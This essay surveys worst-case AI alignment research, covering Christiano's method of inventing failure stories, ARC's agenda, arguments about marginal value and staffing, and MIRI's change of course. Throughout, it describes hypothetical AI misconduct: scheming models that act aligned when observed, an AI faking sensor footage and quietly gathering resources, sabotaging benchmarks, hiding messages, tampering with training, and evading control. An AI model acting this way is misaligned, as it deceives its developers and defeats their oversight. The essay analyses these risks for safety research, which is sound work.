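# Worst-case alignment research: whether it can deliver in time and what it would need to succeed

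## What a worst-case alignment agenda is

AI alignment is the effort to get AI systems to try to do what their developers or users intend. In a small branch of this work, worst-case alignment, researchers look for a way to train AI that would work under every plausible assumption about how AI systems learn, including the unfavorable ones. Most alignment researchers have a less demanding goal. They train a model, watch what it does, correct what they dislike, and study how far the correction carries over.

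Correcting visible behaviour has a known weakness, which comes from how developers train these models. A neural network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples score well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. Developers can check the outputs on the examples they have, but for new inputs they depend on generalisation, the way a network extends what it learned from those examples. Many different settings of the weights give the same good outputs on the examples but different outputs elsewhere.

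Suppose a coding assistant passes every test its developers set. It may be trying to write programs that work. It may be reward-seeking, meaning it pursues whatever training rewards and will cheat where it expects no penalty. Or it may be scheming, meaning it has goals of its own and behaves well so that the developers deploy it unchanged. The test results look alike in all three cases, and the difference appears only when the model can get away with misbehaving. Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) treats the inability to deduce a model's motivations from its outward behaviour as the core of the alignment problem. More testing helps, but it helps less if the model can tell tests from real use.

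### Worst, average and best case

The term "worst case" comes from the analysis of algorithms. A program that looks for a name in an unsorted list of n names by reading from the top needs one step in the best case, when the name comes first, and n steps in the worst case, when it comes last. If the name is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the average is (n + 1)/2 steps. A programmer can rely on the worst-case figure without knowing which lists will turn up, whereas the average is only as reliable as the assumption about where names tend to be.

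The cases in alignment are the possible answers to a set of questions about machine learning: what kind of thing networks learn, how they generalise, and how both change as developers build larger models. Let F be the set of answers that nobody can yet rule out. A best-case method works if the true answer is among the most favourable in F. An average-case method works across most of F, weighted by how likely each answer is. A worst-case method has to work for every answer in F, and a worst-case agenda is a research programme that holds its method to that standard. How demanding the standard is depends heavily on what researchers include in F. Probably no method can meet it if they include every logical possibility, but if they exclude whatever looks unlikely, they are back to the average-case standard.

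### Christiano's procedure

Paul Christiano, who went on to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this idea into a working routine in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Ordinary faults, such as misreading a request or writing poor code, don't count. He focuses on egregious misalignment because it is so far from anything a developer wants that it might be avoidable whatever the facts turn out to be. In the comments, he compares it to a malicious file that makes a computer log its owner's keystrokes when unzipped, which good programmers should be able to prevent whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. A commenter objected that such deception is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody can yet write down a scheme that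 avoids it. Christiano granted that insecure software is also the default, in a sense, but kept his intuition that both are avoidable design mistakes.

Christiano starts with an ordinary training method that has no alignment built in and uses it as a benchmark. He proposes an alternative, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it goes wrong. The proposal fails if the story leads to egregious misalignment, or if it shows that the proposal is uncompetitive because the aligned system is so much more expensive or less capable than the benchmark that developers would not use it. (The extra cost is usually called the alignment tax.) Christiano then repairs the proposal or drops it, and looks for a story in which the next version fails.

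His simplest example is training on human feedback. An AI sees the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to predict the ratings. When deployed, the system searches for a plan whose predicted video would get a high rating.

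In the failure story, the predictive model comes to represent the world more accurately than the raters do. Some of the available plans gain influence in ways that the model predicts but nobody watching the video can see. With enough influence, the AI can take over the cameras and replace the video with fake footage, which can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about. Because the search looks for the highest rating, it selects a plan that quietly gathers resources and fakes the footage.

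Christiano thought this pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and perhaps a long way off. His routine still rules out plain human feedback, because the story contradicts nothing he knows about the world. He does test such stories by filling in the details. For example, an AI designing a new computing cluster might leave a security hole in some configuration files, send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, and end up corrupting the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Adding this detail can show that a story never made sense.

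An obvious repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. Proposals of this type include debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and Christiano's own iterated amplification. Christiano has a story in which all such proposals fail. Training may find its model of the world through a search far too large for any assistant to repeat or remember, and that model may predict things that happen off camera, such as what code a computer is running. The assistants then cannot break the search into pieces and explain it to the raters. Developers who use the off-camera predictions face the problem of the faked film again, because they cannot access the knowledge that would expose it. They could refuse to use the predictions, but they would then lose to competitors who use them. Without the competitiveness condition, refusing would be a perfectly good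 answer.

The next repair, imitative generalisation, restricts the search to models of the world that a person could understand with help. Christiano's story of how this could fail involved an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its training data directly from the simulation. Adding an account of people or cameras would make that model more complicated without improving its predictions. Such an AI is impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it. But an AI that merely reasons in terms lower-level or stranger than human ones raises the same difficulty without the contradiction, so Christiano went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

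Christiano would count two outcomes as success. The first is a precise algorithm for which he can't tell a failure story, and the next step would be to build it and see how it works in practice. The second is that the failure stories combine into a general explanation of why alignment could be impossible, which would reveal what extra assumption about the world any working method needs. When he is stuck, he may add such an assumption explicitly and discard the stories that violate it.

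Christiano sets a low bar for plausibility, counting a failure story until someone shows it to be implausible. One commenter pointed out that a looser standard turns the method into paranoia, which admits anything logically and physically possible, and that a stricter one turns it into ordinary typical-case caution. Christiano replied that worst-case work and paranoia lie on a spectrum and that the line between them need not be firm. He also concedes that the problem statement is very imprecise, unlike those in theoretical computer science, where the worst case might be a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. A theorist can list every point and edge of such a graph, but not everything in a world. Christiano takes some comfort from cryptography, whose founders also began with stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. That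 is a fair precedent, but until alignment has its own exact definitions, the quality of the test depends on how inventive a few researchers are at thinking up failures.

At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments for safety and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible failure story. That is weaker than a proof that no such failure exists, and he says experiments may still turn up failures that nobody foresaw. Experiments would also have to measure quantities that theory leaves open. For example, a theoretical argument might show that the aligned system needs more resources by some bounded factor, but it matters a great deal whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. Before deploying such a system anywhere that failure would be catastrophic, Christiano would want people to attack it with hostile inputs and retrain it under deliberately bad conditions. He expects spending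 on applied work to exceed spending on theory by orders of magnitude even if the theory succeeds, and wants the two to proceed in parallel.

### Worst-case and merely pessimistic

Someone can do worst-case research without expecting the worst. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), passes on Mary Phuong's distinction between believing that things will go badly and choosing to work on the situations in which they do. Cryptographers who design for a permanent eavesdropper make that choice without necessarily believing that someone is always listening. Christiano told a more worried critic that he gave "winging it" a much higher chance of working for long enough than the critic did. Good news about today's models counts against a pessimist's forecast, but a worst-case researcher can keep assuming the bad case as long as it remains plausible. Assuming the worst can also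 make the work easier. A comment on Shlegeris's essay observes that theorems about average cases are often hard to prove and tend to arrive long after the worst-case bounds.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the latest edition of a yearly survey, gives research agendas a "target case". In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful to what it is doing, and models find it hard to deceive anyone without practice. In the worst case, power-seeking is widespread, and models deceive at the first attempt, hide messages in innocent text and tamper with their own training. The pessimistic case covers everything in between, so a method with that label might handle a fair amount of deception and still fail in the worst case.

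Arb Research took the labels from a grid in Ngo's essay but uses them in a different sense. Ngo sorts research by the behaviour it addresses, from a model's average performance to its rare worst misbehaviour. This sorting does not depend on how hard alignment is. Ngo counts adversarial robustness, which means hardening models against inputs designed to break them, as worst-case research, while describing its best remedies as fairly hacky and unprincipled. Christiano would hardly accept such patches as a solution. One reply to Ngo proposes the labels "robust" and "fragile" instead. A fragile method is enough if its users can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one. If they cannot tolerate even one failure, they need a robust method. This distinction is closer to what Christiano means by "worst-case".

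The labels are also the reviewers' best guesses, and researchers have disputed them. Alex Altair, who works on mathematical theories of agency, told the reviewers that the project was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case", and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) now uses the milder label. The same edition applied the pessimistic label to research on how structure forms during training; a year later Arb Research labelled that research worst-case, though it described the work in much the same way. AI control is labelled worst-case in both years. Its researchers assume that models are misaligned and trying to subvert safety measures, then ask how to get useful work out of them anyway. That assumption is as bleak as any of Christiano's, but control researchers build safeguards around a model that may stay misaligned, whereas a worst-case agenda in the sense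 used here has to produce an aligned model.

### The programmes and their size

Four programmes aim at guarantees of roughly this kind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate from a network's weights how often it would do something catastrophic, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what testers have seen, and to train the network until the estimate is acceptably small. Researchers on guaranteed-safe AI want systems with a quantitative guarantee that their outputs meet a formal safety specification, given a formal model of the world. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute is seeking asymptotic guarantees, meaning proofs that a safety process would succeed in the limit, given enough good data, training time and network capacity. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, whose goal is a mathematical theory of agents that covers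 both humans and AIs and defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another.

| Programme | Target case, 2024 | Target case, 2025 | Full-time staff, 2024 | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's "heuristic explanations" | worst | worst | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | "(nearly) worst" | worst | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | no entry | pessimistic | no entry | 5–10 |
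| Learning-theoretic agenda | worst | worst | 3 | 3 |

These staffing figures, from the two editions of the review, are rough, but their order of magnitude is still informative. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, listed some people under several agendas, and stopped counting in November 2025. A reader also pointed out that one entry in the 2025 edition cited papers under titles that do not exist. The 2025 estimates for the four programmes add up to between 19 and 123 people. Most of that range comes from guaranteed-safe AI; the other three together have between 9 and 23. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models by correcting their outputs, the mainstream approach at the large AI companies.

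## The case for working on the hardest version now

Someone can support worst-case research without dismissing other alignment work. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano explains why he has gone back to run the center and calls the field's current research great work. But he sees a 20–30% chance that current methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and he wants another method ready if they do. Several arguments lead to this position, and some of them justify much less than a whole research agenda.

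### Reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris wrote his essay on worst-case thinking after noticing that he was confusing two of these arguments. One applies when an opponent is looking for a way past your defences. Suppose developers have built an unaligned AI, and ten smart people check its proposed actions for hidden traps. Shlegeris expects the AI to come up with something harmful that all ten miss. Very few possible actions are catastrophic, but the AI chooses which actions to propose, so it can pick one of those few. The checkers are safe only if there is no catastrophic action they would miss, or if the AI cannot find one.

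The other argument applies when most of the options are bad, even if nobody is looking for the bad ones. Some researchers think that training has more routes to a deceptive model than to a robustly aligned one. Because nobody is picking the worst model, developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one if half the models training might find were aligned. The argument therefore depends on how common deceptive models are, since a model that could pass every test and then seize power does no harm if training never produces it.

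So an AI may work against its developers even though the training process that produced it does not, and the two call for different responses. Blocking nine of the ten ways a misaligned model could get through training achieves little, because the model can use the tenth. Making training ten times less likely to produce a misaligned model is real progress, but developers train many models, as one comment on the essay points out. If each run had a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a dangerous model, a thousand independent runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

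Neither argument supports a whole worst-case agenda. The possibility of an opponent justifies strict standards wherever a misaligned model might be probing for weaknesses, as in AI control. The claim that most models are bad is a forecast, and Shlegeris thinks people who make it should be ready to argue about what proportion are bad.

A long list of small risks is also a weaker argument for worst-case research than it might seem. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He thinks that unlikely, but he guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. A commenter had seen the same effect at a mortgage company whose software relied on a dozen outside services. Each worked more than 95% of the time, yet the software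 was often down. (At exactly 95% each, with independent failures, all twelve would be working only 54% of the time.) The sensible response is to go through the list and take precautions, because a general theory of alignment would not keep a terrorist off the labelling team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that people's general overoptimism about their plans is another reason for pessimism, but that overoptimism would affect plans for worst-case research too.

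Generality is the reason that does support a whole agenda. Cryptographers assume that someone is always eavesdropping, and a code that is secure under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. If f(x) measures how well a method does in case x, the minimum of f can't exceed its average, so a method that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, though the converse is false. Alignment researchers already make similar but narrower assumptions. They look for competitive methods even though they think companies and governments might cooperate, and some design training schemes on the assumption that nobody can read a model's internals, so that the schemes don't depend on progress in interpretability.

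Christiano applies this reasoning to ARC. In his replies to readers, he says he mainly cares that ARC's methods would probably work even if competitive training always produced models that game the training process. He sees other approaches as bets that developers can adjust some detail of training to get better generalisation without losing much performance.

A method can cover a huge range of possibilities and still fail in practice if the assumptions it keeps don't hold. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, looked for a way to estimate a model's error rate on new data without knowing the right answers. They assumed that each input splits into three parts that are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. Almost everything else about the new data could differ from the training data. If predictors based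 on the three parts agree, they are probably right, so their rate of agreement gives information about the model's accuracy. Steinhardt later wrote that the independence assumption was not really reasonable and that the method was "way too brittle in practice".

### Where a little more progress counts most

Shlegeris's remaining reason concerns where a researcher's effort makes the most difference. Suppose the chance of success, p, depends on the gap between alignment progress a and the difficulty of the problem d through a logistic function:

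p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so a small gain in progress raises p by about p(1 − p) times that gain. The slope is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. An extra 0.1 units of progress would raise a 50% chance to about 52.5%, but a 1% chance only to about 1.1%.

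Eliezer Yudkowsky made the pessimistic half of this argument in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An investor asks a security expert to help a careless company that makes trading drones. The expert puts the odds against the company at a million to one. Some tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still be close to zero. The expert would happily help a project that started with a 15% chance, where the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise the chance to about 47%.

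Nobody knows how difficult alignment is, so a researcher also has to weigh each level of difficulty by how likely it is. The invented numbers below show how this works for an optimist, who puts the overall chance of success at about 79%, and a pessimist, who puts it at about 13%.

| | Easy case | Middle case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in that case | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Slope, p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
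| Optimist's probability for the case | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Optimist's gain per unit of progress | 0.007 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Pessimist's probability for the case | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Pessimist's gain per unit of progress | 0.0005 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

Optimists and pessimists should both work on the middle case, which is worse than optimists expect and better than pessimists expect. Shlegeris says that many prominent alignment researchers put the chance of catastrophe well below 50%, and that this is basically why they concentrate on surprisingly bad scenarios. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who already expects to fail.

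The marginal argument also doesn't extend to the worst case. In the table, even the optimist gains less from the hard case than from any other. A worst-case researcher can answer that the slope measures only small steps. A method that worked whatever the facts turned out to be would raise the chance of success in the hard case from 1% to, say, 99%. A project with a 1-in-40 chance of finding such a method is worth about 2.5 percentage points in the hard case, which is what 0.1 units of ordinary progress adds in the middle case. If the two cases are equally likely, the projects are about equally good. The marginal argument therefore allows for worst-case research, but only as a long shot at a large gain.

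Steinhardt, commenting on Shlegeris's essay, objected that the formula does not really single out even odds. If everyone else is working on cases with a 50% risk of catastrophe and nobody is working on those with a 90% risk, the next researcher should probably take the 90% cases. The slope is 0.09 there and 0.25 at even odds, so the neglected work is the better choice if crowding has made an extra researcher on the 50% cases less than about a third as productive. Judging by Arb Research's head counts, crowding could matter this much. If an extra person's contribution shrinks in proportion to the size of the field, a newcomer to the four programmes that seek guarantees contributes between 4 and 26 times as much as a newcomer to the mainstream work of correcting outputs. Even a factor of 4 more than makes up for the lower slope at 90% risk. At 99% risk, the slope is 25 times lower than at even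 odds, and only the factor of 26, which assumes the lowest head count for those programmes, makes up for it.

Steinhardt ultimately does not favour the hardest cases, and he expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible. Between two equally neglected cases, he would rather work on one with a 10% risk than one with a 50% risk, because the lower-risk problem is probably more tractable. Ideas, skills and organisations built for one case often help in others, which is a reason to choose neglected problems where people can make progress.

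### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar starting point. Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong, and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this process is enough for alignment, people will probably survive. If AI kills everyone, it will probably be because the process failed somewhere, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

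The loop can fail when the fix hides the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and the customers are no better off. He thinks training on human feedback has the same weakness. It may remove some problems, but it also favours behaviour whose faults people systematically overlook, and this can happen even when the model is too weak to plan deception.

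Developers may also fail to ask the right question. For example, someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works perfectly and share the design online, without ever thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. Having a second AI suggest questions doesn't necessarily help, because someone still has to check the answers. Wentworth compares the developers to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser says that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right, and an experiment would mean mixing explosives in his own backyard. Harm that develops slowly is also hard to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed what decades of exposure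 did to people.

Ngo objected in the comments that Wentworth had distinguished too sharply between cases where iteration works and cases where it doesn't. He argued that training on human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and that research on it might determine whether developers succeed. Wentworth replied that companies will do the easy iteration anyway, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs. In his view, alignment researchers who add to that work make a difference only in the small share of cases where the ordinary effort falls just short.

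In the logistic model, the value of further progress depends heavily on the size of that slice. One unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. If the difficulty is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range 20 units wide, and current progress is well inside that range, one more unit raises the overall chance of success by about 5 percentage points. If the range is 200 units wide, the gain is half a point. Wentworth thinks the range is wide and that alignment researchers add little to what companies do anyway. Ngo thinks a good deal of the probability lies in the middle. When Ngo pressed the point, Wentworth said he held a simpler and more extreme view, that relying on iteration fails with probability close to 1. He had presented the two-sided version because it needs fewer assumptions.

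The loop can also fail because attempts run out. One commenter suggested that the real danger is irreversible catastrophe, whether AI improves suddenly or gradually, and Wentworth agreed. Gradual progress allows more attempts, but there is still a deadline, and the problem keeps changing as the systems become more capable. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses the example of Cugnot's steam-powered vehicle, which had no brakes and which he allegedly crashed into a wall. Experience with earlier steam-powered devices, such as pumps, was useful for building a steam carriage, but none of those devices had needed brakes.

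People still disagree about how far experience with today's models carries over. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers have so far met only the easy version of the misalignment they need to worry about. A critic replied that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that accepts it everywhere. Its author suspects that an attempt to build such a superintelligence would probably fail, but still thinks the route is worth examining.

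Wentworth's argument is a good explanation of why ordinary commercial pressure will leave some problems unsolved, but it is weaker support for a worst-case agenda in particular. Tools that expose hidden faults, or rules that allow more time for testing, would also help when trial and error fails, and neither has to work under every plausible assumption about learning.

### Why Christiano would start now

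Waiting until current methods begin to fail could leave too little time to find a replacement. Companies and governments could slow down at that point, and Christiano thinks that buying time could help a lot, but he expects months or years at most and considers even a four-year delay less likely than not. People would spend much of that time on emergencies. Better AI would speed up many kinds of work by then, but he worries that its strategic advice and conceptual research might still be "slop", produced to look good in the short term. Even good answers would be slow to use if people had to understand an unfamiliar field before they could trust them.

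He also doubts that watching the methods fail would teach researchers much. A model that tries to earn a reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is already doing a small version of what worries him. A model that tries to take over the US government would have to be much smarter, but nothing else about it would have to be conceptually new.

Christiano thinks early work is unlikely to be wasted by being designed for the wrong kind of AI. In a 2016 essay, written before transformers (the design behind today's language models) existed, he said developers might reach human-level AI by taking a large neural network with memory and attention and training it by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with rewards. He thinks the essay describes the AI of 2026 well, and he expects AI to change less between now and broadly superhuman AI than it has over the past ten years.

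He expects ARC's contribution to be modest in absolute terms. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include explaining trained networks automatically, before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that doing the work now makes success significantly more likely. Counting some smaller benefits, he estimates that the next few years of ARC's work would reduce the risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

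Christiano does not break that figure down further, but plausible numbers can reproduce it. Suppose that:

- the risk of takeover without ARC's work is 20%;
- ARC's goals have a 10% chance of success;
- 40% of that chance depends on ARC doing the work now, so that without it the chance would be 6%;
- success would halve the risk.

Multiplying these gives 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, even without the smaller benefits. Only the 20% and the 10% are Christiano's. Changing one input at a time gives:

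| Illustrative assumption | Cut in risk, percentage points | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.4 | 19.6% |
| Success would remove all the risk | 0.8 | 19.2% |
| Only 10% of the chance of success depends on working now | 0.1 | 19.9% |
| 1% chance of success | 0.04 | 19.96% |
| 0.1% chance of success | 0.004 | 19.996% |

Halving any input halves the estimate, so the most important input is the one that could be wrong by the largest factor. That is probably the chance of success. Christiano puts it at 10%, but a sceptic could reasonably say 1% or 0.1%, because nobody has done anything like this before. The second most important input is the share that depends on working now. It would shrink towards zero if AI could soon produce the same results without the head start, so the estimate depends heavily on Christiano's account of the rushed months or years.

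The inputs may also be connected, because ARC is more likely to succeed if broadly superhuman AI arrives late, and the extra time would help every other safety effort too. If the risk in those slower cases were 10% instead of 20%, the benefit in the starting example would fall to 0.2 points.

Christiano thinks it fairly likely that current methods could work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, but that a takeover happens anyway because developers apply them badly. He considers this one of the main arguments against working at ARC, and thinks technical people should work on that problem by default. He still defends working at ARC because he thinks few other options offer as much for the effort, and that several gambles of this kind would be worth making together. Fifty independent projects that each removed 2% of the remaining risk would reduce it from 20% to about 7%.

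The gamble may also waste fairly little time if it fails. ARC is making a specific technical bet that experiments can refute, and Christiano thinks that if it is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Those results would bear directly on the 10% figure, the least certain number in the calculation.

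## The case that such work will come too late

Christiano himself estimates that ARC has about a 90% chance of failing to reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. Some critics doubt that anyone could ever reach a worst-case target, and others think it is too far off. They disagree about what to do instead. One camp would put the effort into today's models, where researchers can test an idea and use it in the next release if it works. The other thinks that no alignment research will be ready in time, and wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The best-known advocate of a halt is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent most of its history doing alignment research.

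### Whether the worst case is solvable

Jacob Steinhardt expects most worst-case assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible, though he is not hostile to them and wrote his doctoral thesis about them. He argues that in machine learning, the no-free-lunch theorem usually rules out a solution that works in every case.

Suppose there are 16 possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of eight. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the other eight. If any of these could be correct, then for every set of predictions there is one labelling that makes all eight wrong. Averaged over the 256 labellings, every learner gets four right, which is no better than tossing a coin. Learning works in practice because similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Without any assumption of this kind, a researcher has no reason to expect anything about new inputs.

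Steinhardt's own work with Liang shows that an independence assumption can give the kind of guarantee a worst-case alignment researcher would like. Under that assumption, the number of unlabelled examples they need to estimate a model's error rate does not depend on how many weights the model has, and the guarantee holds however the model was trained. But the method cannot detect one sort of failure. If a model learns to tell pictures of 0 from pictures of 1, and someone then swaps the meanings of the two labels, the unlabelled pictures look exactly as before, so the method has to assume that the labels match up in the most favourable way.

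One reply in the discussion of Shlegeris's essay argues that the answer depends on which guarantee researchers ask for. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but an algorithm can guarantee low regret, meaning that it does almost as well as the best of some set of alternatives. Suppose an algorithm follows one of N weather forecasters each day, chosen at random but favouring those with good records. Over T days, its expected number of mistakes is at most √(T ln N / 2) more than the best forecaster's, whatever the weather. With 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 days, that is about 186 extra mistakes. The guarantee still holds if all the forecasters are useless, but the algorithm is then useless too.

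Christiano's target is modest in a similar way. The aligned system must perform about as well as an unaligned benchmark, however good or bad that is, and must not deliberately deceive its developers. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule this out. But unlike low regret, Christiano's target is not supported by a proof. The reply says only that in the worst case it is sensible to hope for a robot that won't deliberately murder its owner.

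Steinhardt also cited Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that was trying to train a language model never to describe an injury, whatever text it was asked to continue. He expected full robustness to be impossible with the techniques available, and thought that even a fairly restricted attacker would succeed unless the model lost accuracy. He still thought the attempt was worth making for what it would teach. Redwood's training roughly doubled the effort needed to find a failure, whereas at least one reader had hoped it would increase that effort by many orders of magnitude. Steinhardt's forecast has held up well in that case, although ARC's goal is a little less strict, because it can tolerate some bad inputs as long as the chance of catastrophe is acceptably small.

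None of this shows that worst-case alignment is impossible, but any method that works will probably rest on some assumption about the world. Cryptographers accept such assumptions. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved. Christiano's routine lets him add an assumption when he is stuck, though one reader of his essay complained that alignment researchers are far too reluctant to do so. Shlegeris would keep a pessimistic assumption until someone convinced him that it made the problem impossible. That is reasonable for a researcher with plenty of time, but methods that assume less usually take longer to find, so a researcher with a deadline may have to settle for an assumption that only looks likely.

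### Putting the effort into current models

Steinhardt thinks that many assumptions grounded in experiments will hold quite far, up to AI with general human-level ability. Human values may be an example. Before large language models, it was unclear how to teach them to a machine. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that training on human text now produces models that understand human values "fairly innately". These models may not act on those values, but developers no longer have to write them down from scratch.

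Some people who run alignment work at AI companies are encouraged by recent results. Jan Leike of Anthropic, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), recalls being nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about models that cheated on tests and deceived evaluators. By the end of the year he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI try to provoke misbehaviour from the model while another judges the result, and its models improved markedly on this test in six months. The remedies were simple. For example, the company found and removed training data that made a model more likely to notice when it was being tested, which left the model less aware of tests and better behaved.

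Boaz Barak of OpenAI is encouraged for a different reason. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he argues that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep them safe. Developers see little scheming or collusion, so they can use models to monitor other models. Leike, writing two months earlier, thought people could still read and understand what models produce, and described this as alignment "on easy mode". The two disagree about where the hard part begins. If Barak is right, some of the evidence Leike was waiting for is already in, and it is favourable. Barak adds that if models did start scheming, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

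Leike thinks people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He doesn't think today's methods will work unchanged on superintelligence, or that they need to. If people can build such an AI, they don't need to find a method now that works under every plausible assumption.

This leads to the argument that researchers' time is better spent on practical work. Nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often from crude tricks that nobody could justify in theory, and researchers who are good at experiments are scarce. If a theory arrives after the deadline, the year spent on it is lost, when the same year could have gone into removing bad training data and improving a model that millions of people use. Christiano's worry that developers will apply adequate methods badly is an argument of this kind against his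 own project.

His figures allow a rough comparison. He expects the next few years of ARC's work to cut the risk of an AI takeover by about 0.4 percentage points. ARC lists five full-time researchers, so each would contribute 0.08 points. Arb Research counted more than 500 people working on correcting models' outputs. If each of those people contributed as much, they would together remove 40 points, which is plausible only if the risk without them would be about 60% instead of 20%. So Christiano's estimate implies that a researcher at ARC probably does a good deal more than the average researcher in the mainstream. A sceptic who gives ARC a 1% chance of success would get 0.008 points per researcher, and the mainstream would match that by removing 4 points between them. (The next person to join a crowded field adds less than the average, which helps ARC. ARC also expects to grow rapidly, and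 that would spread the benefit over more people.)

The usual reply is that worst-case research is a very small part of the field. Christiano thinks that building scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, and asks only for "a bit of effort" on fundamentally new methods. In *Returning to ARC*, he says his 2016 essay on the subject leaned too far towards new methods. If all five of ARC's researchers moved to mainstream alignment work, they would add at most 1% to it. Their absence matters more if they are unusually able, or if they could do something there that few others can. Christiano spends one day a week at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has said he may increase his advisory work again later, and a sceptic about ARC could reasonably prefer that he did so now.

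Another objection to the opportunity-cost argument is that more work on current methods may achieve less than the companies' results suggest. A reader of *Returning to ARC* claimed that a recent wave of hacking incidents had involved all the leading models at roughly similar rates, even though their developers had spent very different amounts on alignment. This is one person's impression, but if accurate, it would be evidence that extra effort of this kind does not reliably make models safer.

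Even some optimists don't want more people working on current models. The critic who compared misalignment to a fallen bridge thinks Anthropic's researchers should continue because their work is succeeding, but everyone else should do something different. For Barak, the worst news is that society is unprepared for AI and shows no sign of getting ready. Someone who agrees with both would advise a talented newcomer against joining either ARC or mainstream alignment research.

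Christiano answers that if current methods eventually fail, they will only have given researchers time to develop another approach, and that time will be much less useful if nobody has already started on one. Critics can reply that AI will be doing much of the research by then. Christiano expects AI to help, but many copies of a model can't easily divide up work that must be done in sequence. Having a few people start early is a small effort that guards against this problem, provided that their work has a real chance of being useful. Steinhardt questions whether it does, so saying that few people are needed doesn't answer his objection.

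### MIRI's turn from research to a ban

MIRI has changed course several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for an agent to reason and pursue goals. In 2017 it began a new research push that involved much more engineering. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

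MIRI's history doesn't prove that foundational theory can't deliver, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The programme whose failure Soares announced was the engineering-heavy one, and the theorists carried on at a smaller scale for several more years. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, also judged in a strategy statement that the whole field had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most researchers were working on topics outside the core difficulties (MIRI, 2024).

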